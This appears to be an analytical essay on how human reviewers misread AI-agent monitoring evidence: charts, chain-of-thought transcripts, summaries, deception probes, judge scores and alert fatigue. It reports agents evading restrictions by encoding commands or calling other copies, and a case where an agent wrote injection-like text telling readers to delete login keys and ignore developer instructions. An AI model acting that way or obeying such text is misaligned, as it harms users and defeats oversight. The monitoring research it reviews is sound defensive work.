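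Adding a range to a chart doesn't reliably prevent false discoveries. In a second experiment, Koonchanok and colleagues had 120 people state their beliefs before seeing the data. For one group, they shaded the range in which 95% of new points should fall. For another, they used red for points that contradicted the person's beliefs. Neither addition reliably changed the false discovery rate, which stayed at around 45% in every group. In *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024), people made many comparisons and earned more for cautious decisions. Some uncertainty displays reduced false discoveries in this task, but not to the level that a statistical correction achieves.

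*Colour Blinded by the Noise* (Mason, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why some displays fail. The researchers adapted the colour-blindness test in which a number is hidden among coloured dots. Each dot stood for an uncertain estimate, like a region on a map, and 137 people looked for the number in 125 images. The researchers varied how much the number's dots differed from the background, how uncertain each estimate was, and which of five designs they used. A good design should make the number harder to see as the evidence for it weakens.

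- On a plain map, where colour shows only the best estimate, uncertainty had no detectable effect on whether people saw the number.
- A bivariate map, which also makes colours duller as uncertainty rises, did no better at hiding unreliable patterns.
- A map that blends neighbouring colours as uncertainty rises did hide patterns, but at the highest level of uncertainty it turned a single colour and hid strong, real differences too.
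- Two designs that draw 50 possible values for each dot, and show them as a mosaic or as overlapping transparent layers, came closest to a statistical test. They still left the number too visible when uncertainty was high and not visible enough when it was low.

When an image contained no number, people reported one only about 3% of the time. They could answer "no number" and knew what shapes to look for, so this rate doesn't show how often someone would see a meaningful pattern on a dashboard.

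For an AI company, the most relevant chart is a heat map with a row for each agent, a column for each hour and a colour for the average suspicion score. Cells based on two or three transcripts will often have extreme colours by chance. Mason and colleagues' results suggest that filling those cells with a mosaic of possible scores might stop a reviewer from seeing a false cluster, but greying them slightly won't. The mosaic could also hide a real cluster, so the company should keep the plain version available.

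### Axes, smoothing and averages

Suppose the share of flagged runs rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. On an axis from 0 to 2%, the line climbs a tenth of the panel's height. On an axis from 0.95% to 1.25%, it climbs two-thirds. When a dashboard automatically fits each panel's axis to its own data, even trivial noise fills the panel. But an axis that always starts at zero can flatten a change that matters. Fixing the axis to the measure's normal range, for example three standard deviations either side of its average, avoids both problems as long as the panel clearly marks any values outside that range.

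Smoothing a chart removes noise but can create waves. In a seven-day moving average, each value shares six of its seven days with the value before it. Even if the daily counts are random, neighbouring values on the smoothed line have a correlation of about 0.86, so the line drifts up and down as if the agents had gone through busy and quiet phases. Smoothing can also hide an event. If an agent makes 60 forbidden requests in one hour and none in the rest of the day, a 24-hour average shows 2.5 an hour.

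Averages across agents have the same weakness. A mean of five deletions per agent could describe 100 agents with five deletions each, or 99 agents with none and one with 500. Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, warn that software which aggregates data by default leads analysts to overlook variation and draw conclusions the data can't support. Splitting the data into small groups creates false extremes. If 1% of all runs are flagged and 100 teams have five runs each, about five of those teams will have a flag rate of 20% or more by chance, which would put them at the top of a ranking by flag rate.

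These settings also add to the multiple comparisons. A reviewer who tries three axis ranges, three smoothing windows and two ways of grouping agents has looked at 18 versions of the same chart. The versions overlap heavily, so they aren't 18 independent chances of a false alarm, but the most dramatic one will exaggerate what happened. Choosing the settings before looking at the data avoids this. If a reviewer changes them later, the report should also include the original chart.

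### From a real pattern to a cause

A pattern can pass all these checks and still mislead people about its cause. Suppose agents with network access delete more files than agents without it, and the difference is far too large to be chance. Network access might lead to deletions, or the company might give network access to the agents that do clean-up work, in which case the job explains both the access and the deletions.

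Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, studied this mistake in three online experiments, with examples such as students who eat breakfast more often and have higher grades. Participants correctly agreed that the two things were correlated, but many also agreed that one caused the other. They agreed with the causal claim most strongly when the data appeared as text or a bar chart, and less strongly when it appeared as a scatterplot. The bar charts had put the students into two groups, so the researchers then varied the grouping and the type of mark separately. People tended to read more causation into data that was more heavily aggregated. But when the level of aggregation was the same, they read more causation into lines and dots than into bars, so replacing the bars on a dashboard wouldn't solve the problem.

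A scatterplot with one dot per agent would at least show how much the two groups overlap. To get closer to the cause, the company could compare agents with and without network access that do the same job. If the difference disappears, the job probably explains it. If the difference remains, the access may matter, but the chart still can't show whether any agent deleted files for a purpose. To find that out, a reviewer has to read what the agents did.

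## Reading intent into transcripts, summaries and scores

A transcript holds much better evidence about purpose than a chart does, but it also suggests purpose far more strongly. A line on a chart can at most resemble a living thing, while a chain of thought contains first-person sentences such as "I should check whether the rule covers scripts", which in ordinary life come from someone deciding what to do. Words like "wait" add to the effect because they seem to show someone changing their mind.

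*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes cues that lead people to see a model as thinking. A typical chain of thought presents the answer as the end of an orderly series of steps, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption". People describe their own careful thinking in the same way, so they easily describe the model as thinking too. Many products hide the full text and show a summary written by a smaller model, or only a status label such as "reflecting" or "evaluating". These labels are part of the interface and may not match what the model is computing.

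The paper is mainly about misplaced trust, for example in medicine. Lack and colleagues argue that human-like wording doesn't create trust by itself. It makes a system seem able to reason, and people then rely on the system if they also think it competent. For staff who look for misbehaviour, the same wording could make them wrongly suspicious, because a system that seems able to reason also seems able to plot. This is an extrapolation from the paper, which offers arguments rather than an experiment.

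A related problem is that any narrative reduces parallel processes to a single sequence. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares this to the human brain, which runs many processes at once but gives people a single stream of experience. If an agent writes "the download is blocked, so I'll use a script", a reviewer sees one cause and one decision. The computation may have depended just as much on the wording of the task and on tendencies learned in training.

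### Which sentence led to which

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which parts of a chain of thought influenced later parts. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved 15 simple maths problems. The researchers deleted one sentence of the reasoning and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced the original. They switched off the models' randomness so that only the deletion could have caused the change.

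The 80 participants each answered 50 questions. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning up to a target sentence, and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. It also included a hint, the opening words of what the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing. All the participants had degrees and spoke English as their first language, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

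On average, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. Having a scientific background, being familiar with reasoning text and spending longer on a question made no detectable difference.

One of the problems shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint seems the obvious one. The problem itself gives the length, so the model could presumably restate it without that earlier sentence. Without the step-by-step remark, the model started on something else.

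Agreement between readers was a poor guide to the right answer. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time. A second reviewer who interprets a transcript the same way as the first may do so only because they share reading habits.

Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that something in its text steered readers towards wrong answers. But there were only about 25 questions per model, and everyone answered the same ones, so a few odd questions could account for much of the gap. The small overall advantage over guessing is uncertain for the same reason.

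The experiment has other limits. Both models date from 2025, and the problems were so easy that the models got every one right. Deleting one sentence at a time also misses duplicated information, because if two sentences contain the same fact, removing either may change nothing even though the model needs one of them. The test measured influence on a later sentence, which may have had no bearing on the answer. Most importantly, nobody asked participants about intent, so the result doesn't show that reviewers judge intent correctly 29% of the time. It does undermine arguments in which a reviewer points to one sentence as the reason for what the agent did next.

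A later test measured influence on the final answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small Qwen3 models restart their reasoning 50 times from each step, and counted how often they reached the same final answer as before. The importance of a step is then

advantage = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing from just before it)

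In one geometry problem, the model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which had no effect on its final answer. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, and that step raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. A reader would have little reason to treat the two sentences differently.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than ten points, which only about 2% of steps in the main test set did. AI judges then tried to pick out those steps from the text. Judges without special training did better than chance but far worse than the measurements allowed. Trained judges did well when the model's answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55–60% were consequential, compared with 8–16% when the answer was right. The gap may be partly due to an easy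 clue, because in wrong answers the decisive step was often the one that stated the answer.

These judges were AI models and the problems were mostly mathematical, so the study doesn't show how well people would do. It suggests that Levy and colleagues' participants weren't just careless, since part of the information is hard to recover from the text. It also gives some support to reading "wait" as a sign of a real change, because in correct responses, steps that expressed uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential, though most still weren't.

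*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes how people searched for errors in long chains of thought. Some examined the plan, some checked the key assumptions, and others looked for places where the model repeated itself. Many found the text too long to hold in mind and struggled to connect premises to conclusions where the model corrected itself.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on intent, Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 stories whose narrator most readers thought was in the wrong, with or without a cue suggesting otherwise. The cue raised the share of answers that the narrator was not in the wrong from 37% to 95%. It also lowered the share of chains of thought with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. So in most of the runs with the cue, the model had effectively reached its answer before it began to reason.

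A reviewer could see the same thing in a transcript where an agent weighs a rule for two paragraphs and then breaks it. The passage reads like a decision, but the agent might have broken the rule whatever it wrote there. That wouldn't excuse the agent, since a firm tendency to break the rule could be worse than one bad decision. But the reviewer would need other evidence of intent, such as reruns with a clearer prohibition.

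### Why reasoning text is still worth reading

Text can be good evidence of misbehaviour even if it's a poor guide to causes. In the earlier example of flagged retries, the phrase "get around this" raised the probability of intent from 2% to 11%. It would do so even if deleting the phrase never changed what the agent did next.

Du and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, which found that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Its title adds that models then "struggle to evade monitors". Complicated sabotage would probably take a lot of reasoning, so it may be easier to detect in the text than a simple bad habit. In Levy and colleagues' test, by contrast, the models hardly needed to reason about the maths problems.

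OpenAI's experience suggests the same. Its monitor reads an agent's reasoning along with everything else the agent saw and did. It flagged every case that employees had reported independently, as well as others they hadn't. The behaviour it found included encoding commands to disguise them and calling other copies of the agent to get past restrictions. Matching employee reports is an easy test, though, and the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning helped beyond the actions alone.

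A missing statement of intent is much weaker evidence than a stated one. Among the flagged retries, 8 of the 20 knowing evasions lack the phrase, and so do 882 of the 980 innocent cases, so its absence lowers the probability of intent only from 2% to 0.9%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a similar pattern in more than 9,000 tests on 11 models. The models almost never mentioned hints placed in the questions unprompted, but when asked, they said they had noticed them.

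Asking an agent whether it knew about a rule could produce a false confession. When Mehta required models to report hints, they also reported hints that didn't exist. One precaution is to remove the rule from a copy of the transcript and ask the agent the same question there. If it still says that it knew, its answer to the original question is weak evidence.

### Summaries that supply a motive

Many reviewers see a summary before they see any reasoning. Summaries save a lot of time, but their verbs can imply things that the log doesn't support. Each of the following could describe the retried download from the earlier example.

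| Summary | What the wording adds to the log |
|---|---|
| "The download failed with an error. The agent then fetched the package with a script." | Nothing |
| "The agent worked around the failed download." | A goal |
| "The agent evaded the network rule." | Knowledge of the rule and a choice to get past it |
| "The agent quietly evaded the network rule." | Concealment |

A summary can also suggest a motive by leaving things out. Suppose an agent retried 15 failed commands, only one of which had been blocked by a company rule. A summary that mentions only that retry makes the agent look as if it chose to defy the rule, although the full transcript shows that it retried whatever failed. Nobody has measured how much such choices affect reviewers of AI agents. The nearest evidence is the stock market experiment, in which the choice of verb changed what people expected prices to do. That effect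 is reason enough to control the wording of alerts.

A coherent account can also make people overlook real problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and leaves a trace of its plans, actions and screenshots.

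In the first study, participants found the trace long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent had added three items to a shopping basket, according to the log. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained two.

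The second study compared three types of summary for finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited text explained the answer, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote.

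In the third study, the researchers linked a specification to the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary one. Each participant judged two right answers and two wrong answers with each display.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
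| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Counts calculated from the percentages and averages reported by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues show that people recognised no more wrong answers with the new display than with the ordinary one. Accuracy rose only because people accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary display. With the new display, people recognised errors about 40 seconds faster on average, but they were also more confident when they missed one.

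These results are uncertain because the studies had so few participants. The overall effect on confidence could be zero or negative, and the estimated range for the effect on people who accepted wrong answers barely excludes zero. The studies also concerned mistakes in ordinary errands, and participants didn't have to judge intent. Still, if reviewers grow more confident after a company redesigns its transcript viewer, that doesn't prove the new design works. Reviewers could feel reassured about an agent that had knowingly broken a rule because they saw a tidy list of satisfied requirements, or condemn one that hadn't because they read a tidy story of evasion.

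### What a deception score measures

Some monitoring tools produce a number instead of a story. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether a property such as deception is present. A deception score of 0.93 looks like a measurement of hidden intent, the last of the four claims.

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published deception probes on new text that contained falsehoods or lies, but in which nobody was trying to mislead the user. In one example, the model plays an actor who rehearses a student's false excuse for late work. In another, it translates somebody else's lie into Spanish. One probe had been trained on factual statements that a model was told to complete truthfully or falsely, and the other on role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie.

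Both probes classified 87–100% of the honest responses as deceptive when the model was being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only", responding to counterfactual prompts or reciting a line. Their false-positive rates were below 36% when the model spoke as an alien, or paraphrased or translated a lie. When it spoke as a medieval peasant with medieval beliefs, the role-play probe was wrong 96% of the time and the other probe 4%. The probes seem to respond more to falsehood, role-play or the subject of deception than to an attempt to deceive.

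Because all the test material was honest, it can't show how many real lies the probes would catch, so d′ can't be calculated. Gupta and colleagues also caution that other probes and models may behave differently. Sarcasm is presumably rare in the work of coding agents, but an agent that writes test cases for a fraud detector routinely has to produce convincing lies. A company should measure a probe's false alarms on its own agents' legitimate work before labeling the probe's output "deception" on a dashboard.

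Scores from AI judges have a different weakness in that they depend heavily on the judging setup. Gupta and colleagues trained a small model on a harmless set of unpopular tastes in art and music, then had AI judges rate its answers to unrelated questions. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. The researchers kept the answers the same but varied the judge and whether scores of exactly 50 and 30 counted.

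| Judge | Scores on the boundary don't count | Scores on the boundary count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.7% misaligned | 9.6% misaligned |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.0% misaligned | 12.9% misaligned |

On a dashboard, a rise from 3.7% to 12.9% would look as if misbehaviour had more than tripled. The boundary matters so much because many answers score exactly 30. For a model that other researchers had trained on legal material, the same change moved the rate from 27% to 42%. Averaging all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, removes this problem and gives 5.9% for the model in the table under either rule, though it doesn't settle which judge is right.

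One of Anthropic's monitors likewise flagged about three times as much traffic once it had to reason in writing before scoring. The new version may well have been better. Whenever a company changes a judge, it should rescore a fixed set of old transcripts so that staff can tell how much of any rise in flags comes from the new judge.

The answer key can also depend on facts that the system was never given. Gupta and colleagues checked DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for testing whether models deceive, and found that 27 of them left out a necessary fact in at least one version. In one, a client has obtained a certificate for a $50,000 donation, and the model has to answer a tax auditor. The fact that the client never made the donation appears only in the answer key. A model that presents the certificate would fail the test for deception, although it could not have known that the certificate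 was false.

Gupta and colleagues therefore want researchers to say which kind of claim their evidence supports. Behavioural evidence shows what a system does and how often, functional evidence shows what harm follows, and causal evidence shows why the system does it. A claim about intent needs causal evidence, which requires changing something and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Their proposal is part of a wider dispute over claims that AI systems scheme.

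Critics of such standards reply that calls for more evidence long delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels, and that missing a dangerous system could cause enormous harm. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify monitoring and precautions, but they object to describing it as conclusive.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Looking inside a model for the mechanism behind its behaviour can mislead, just as a score can. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of comparisons.

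The paper reproduces this mistake with a version of the language model BERT whose internal connections were set at random. The model had learned nothing, yet some of its internal activity correlated with whether a film review was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove those correlations. A probe trained on the activity also predicted this better than chance, which is harder to dismiss. A random network still reacts differently to different words, so a probe can learn to detect words such as "terrible" from its activity, even though the network has no concept of a bad review.

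*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in a popular tool, the sparse autoencoder. It breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another AI model describes what each feature responds to, and a test checks how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In many settings, especially with larger models, descriptions of random networks scored about as well as descriptions of trained ones. When the researchers fed in noise instead of consistent words, scores fell almost to chance.

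The descriptions of the random networks could still be accurate, because many of the features responded to a single word and a description can report that correctly. The trained models also had more abstract features in their later layers, which didn't show in the average score. Labels can mislead a reviewer, since a feature called "concealment" might respond only to the word "hide", which is common in the code of ordinary web pages.

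More than one explanation of a network's behaviour can get a perfect score. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found many different sets of neurons that each accounted perfectly for the same behaviour, and several valid interpretations of a single set. They also found incompatible explanations for random networks. Large language models may differ, but nobody can search them exhaustively to check.

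*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of a network and checking whether the result from the real one stands out, much like the lineup for charts. If a company says that a feature for concealment was active when an agent left a workaround out of its report, it should also say how often an equally convincing feature label would turn up in a random network. It should then check how often the feature is active in ordinary reports that omit harmless details. Even if the feature passes both checks, it may have had no effect on what the agent wrote.

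### An agent asked the time hundreds of times

A case OpenAI found while monitoring its own coding agents shows how much two readings of the same text can differ. After an automated loop had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began to write text that looked like a user's instructions to an AI system. One instruction was to delete the folder that holds a user's login keys, without asking first. Another passage said that the user was angry, was threatening to fire the reader, and insisted that the reader ignore the developer's instructions.

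Prompt injection is planting text to make an AI system follow someone else's orders. OpenAI thought the behaviour looked "more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at prompt injection". A commenter disagreed and thought the character the model was playing had become angry at the repetition and was trying to make it stop. Another suggested the agent had realised it was talking to a simple program and wanted to get out of a tedious conversation.

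Someone replied that deleting login keys wouldn't stop the loop, and suggested that the agent might be reproducing training examples meant to teach it to resist prompt injection. The second commenter answered that deleting the keys could work if the questions came from another computer that used them to connect, and that a desperate person would try things unlikely to succeed. But if every useless attempt counts as a sign of desperation, no output could count against the anger reading. "Confusion" is just as hard to refute unless someone says what a confused agent would not do.

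The way to separate them is to rerun the loop with changes for which the two readings predict different results.

| Change to the run | If the agent is confused | If the agent is trying to end the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Give it a command that ends the session | It rarely uses the command, and the strange text continues | It uses the command, and the strange text stops |
| Tell it that nothing reads or acts on its replies | The strange text continues | It writes fewer instructions |
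| Ask hundreds of different trivial questions | The strange text becomes rarer | The strange text continues |
| Replace the questions with equally long, repetitive text that asks for nothing | Strange text still appears | It has less reason to write instructions |

The command that ends the session is probably the best test. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent was trying to end the loop. The reviewer expects an agent with that aim to use the command in 80% of reruns, and a confused agent to use it in 10%. If the agent uses the command in the first rerun, the probability that it was trying to end the loop rises to 67%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to about 5%. Some agents may use any command they are given, so as a control the reviewer should offer the same command in a short, ordinary conversation and see whether the agent ends that too.

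Even a clear result wouldn't show that the agent was angry. If it left as soon as it could, a goal of stopping would explain its behaviour without any emotion. Anger would become a more useful hypothesis if the agent ignored an easy exit and kept writing harmful instructions, but only when provoked. How serious the case was doesn't depend on which reading is correct. If another agent had obeyed the instruction, the user would have lost the login keys either way, so the monitor was right to flag the run.

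The answer matters for OpenAI's broader claim that it had seen no evidence of motives, such as self-preservation, beyond the task a user had set. The task here was to tell the time, so if the reruns showed that the agent was trying to end the loop, the company would have to count this case as an exception.

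## How rare events and repeated alarms change judgement

Real reviewers probably don't keep the same criterion from the first transcript to the last, as the imaginary reviewer of 1,000 transcripts did. How much evidence people demand depends on how often they have recently seen a real case, whether anyone corrects them, and how many past alarms were false. Some of these influences lead reviewers to demand more evidence and others less, so the same reviewer could miss real intent in one transcript and see intent that isn't there in the next.

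### Rare targets are easy to miss

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how well people find a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This rise in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. Two years later, Wolfe's group found a similar rise when people searched simulated luggage X-rays for guns and knives.

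When targets are rare, what changes is mainly people's criterion, meaning how readily they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more inclined to say that no target was there, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell whether a target was there, didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because larger studies tended to find smaller shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data.

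A stricter criterion can be a sensible response to rarity. Suppose that when targets were common, people in the 2005 experiment had also raised false alarms on 7% (an invented figure) of the empty displays. If d′ stayed the same, the shift that raised misses from 7% to 30% would have cut false alarms to about 0.8%. With targets in 1% of displays, the stricter criterion is the best trade-off if a miss is about six times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is much worse than that, as with a bomb or a tumour, people have become too strict.

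Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones to a breast-screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the cases were cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the session. People may also concentrate harder in a study session, so rarity might not explain the whole gap.

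How often people miss a kind of target seems to depend on how rare that kind is. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer could likewise be good at recognising agents that retry blocked downloads, which come up every week, but overlook the one agent a year that edits its own log, and that miss would hardly change the reviewer's average hit rate.

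Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses are slips, in which people see the target but have already pressed "no" out of habit. They found that people could catch such mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer. Later work hasn't supported haste as a general explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to mind wandering. An undo button would help with slips and shorter shifts might help with mind wandering, but neither would correct too strict a criterion for reporting a target.

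A company also can't count on alarming behaviour to attract attention by itself. In *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, people missed rare threatening targets much as they missed other rare ones. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and making them slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also raised false alarms.

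### Rare cases can also widen a category

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people expanded a category when examples of it became rare. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and said whether each was blue. For some participants, blue dots became rare after the first 200 trials. By the end, these people were calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. People whose mix of dots stayed the same showed no such change.

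The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people called more neutral faces threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people playing the part of an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones. With dots, the effect persisted when people were warned that blue would become rarer and when they were told to be consistent, even if they were paid to be. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer dots blue.

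Other groups have replicated the shift in colour judgements, but it doesn't always appear. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) cite studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. They also describe an experiment in which the effect shrank or disappeared when researchers added more extreme examples to the rare category. That result fits the theory that people judge each item against others they have seen recently. A reviewer who hasn't seen blatant sabotage for months may therefore find a vague status report more sinister than before.

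Such a shift could hide a company's progress. Suppose better training cuts the real cases among 1,000 flagged transcripts from 20 to 4, and the reviewer still has a d′ of 2. The table shows what happens if the criterion then stays at the midpoint or moves by 0.3 in either direction. (The size of the shift is invented. At the midpoint, the false-alarm rate is 15.9%, which the earlier table rounded to 16%.)

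| Situation | Correct reports | False reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 20 real cases, criterion at the midpoint | 17 | 155 | 172 |
| After: 4 real cases, same criterion | 3.4 | 158 | 161 |
| After: 4 real cases, looser criterion | 3.6 | 241 | 245 |
| After: 4 real cases, stricter criterion | 3.0 | 96 | 99 |

With the looser criterion, the reviewer reports intent about 40% more often than before, although real cases have fallen by 80%. With the stricter one, the reviewer reports it far less often but misses one of the four remaining cases.

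### Why the two effects differ

Feedback explains much of the difference. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether dots were blue, with or without feedback after each answer. Partway through, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. People then became less likely to call a given dot blue if they got feedback, and more likely if they didn't. Results were similar when people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, except that those who had just done the task with feedback kept their stricter criterion when the feedback stopped.

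Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and so become stricter. People without feedback notice only that they rarely say "blue", so they may suspect they have become too strict and loosen their standard.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found the same pattern when people searched for a letter T among Ls. Making the T rarer increased misses when people received feedback, but without feedback it increased false alarms and had no reliable effect on misses.

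When targets become rare, people broaden their idea of what counts as a target less consistently than they miss targets. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 people from medical laboratories to pick out abnormal blood cells. When these cells became rarer, both groups became stricter about calling a cell abnormal if they had feedback, though the professionals did so less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably. People can also become stricter without feedback if they already know that the target is rare.

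Reviewing AI transcripts involves both kinds of task. Finding one important line among several thousand is a search, so rarity should lead to misses. Deciding whether that line shows intent is more like judging whether a dot is blue, as in the study by Levari and colleagues, because the cases vary by degree, people disagree about the boundary, and reviewers seldom learn the right answer. Reviewers may therefore start to see intent in more cases as clear examples become rare. The same reviewer could miss a line showing that the AI deleted a log and then read defiance into a clumsy sentence.

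Any feedback reviewers get is probably one-sided. Reviewers who escalate a case may hear what the investigation found, but nobody investigates the transcripts they dismissed. When real cases are rare, reviewers will mostly hear that the agent was innocent. That would raise their criterion for escalating, and they would never learn about the resulting misses.

A company can also raise the prevalence of real misbehaviour in a reviewer's queue without changing its agents, by using a better filter to remove innocent transcripts. In an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert, quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, people raised more false alarms when 98% of the bags contained a target. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, which used pictures of skin lesions, a batch of cases with feedback changed how people judged the next batch. Someone who spends the morning grading tests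 designed to make agents misbehave may flag ordinary traffic more readily in the afternoon.

### False alarms and the "cry wolf" effect

In the fable, villagers stop answering a boy who shouts "wolf" too often, and a real wolf then eats the sheep. Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means staying idle when it is silent. A reviewer complies with an AI monitor by taking its flags seriously and relies on it by leaving unflagged transcripts alone.

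In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance (acting on an alarm), and missed events should reduce reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm). Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, in which 32 students steered a cursor while an automated aid monitored for system failures. An aid that missed failures seemed to reduce only reliance. An aid that raised false alarms reduced both and harmed overall performance more. So an automated monitor with too many false alarms might lead reviewers to ignore its flags and to spend time searching transcripts it had correctly left unflagged.

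People often answer an unreliable alarm only some of the time. In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), about nine in ten participants answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true. This is a poor strategy if they choose which alarms to answer at random. When a quarter of alarms are true, someone who answers a random quarter of them misses three quarters of the real problems. Answering every alarm is better if missing a real problem is more than three times as bad as answering a false alarm, and answering none is better if it is less than three times as bad.

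False alarms don't always have this effect. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 collision warnings at American air traffic control centres, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but there was no sign that they were ignoring true ones or reacting more slowly. They could see the traffic for themselves and had often redirected the aircraft before the warning sounded. This suggests that a reviewer who can open the full transcript is less likely to start ignoring flags than one who sees only a score.

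Security analysts, who check alerts about possible computer break-ins, work under similar conditions. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 analysts. The analysts complained of too many false positives, but attributed most of them to "benign triggers", in which the software had correctly detected something that turned out to be legitimate. The same thing happens when a monitor flags an AI agent for bypassing a rule during an authorised test. The monitor has correctly detected unusual behaviour, and only the claim about intent is false. If the company records the flag as "false", reviewers may learn to distrust a monitor that works.

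Taking flags less seriously is reasonable up to a point. A reviewer who learns that 2% of a monitor's flags are real should begin by assuming a 2% chance that any new flag is real. But a reviewer who starts dismissing flags unread can no longer tell real ones from false ones (d′ is zero), and would miss even an agent that stated its plan in the first line.

### Approval fatigue

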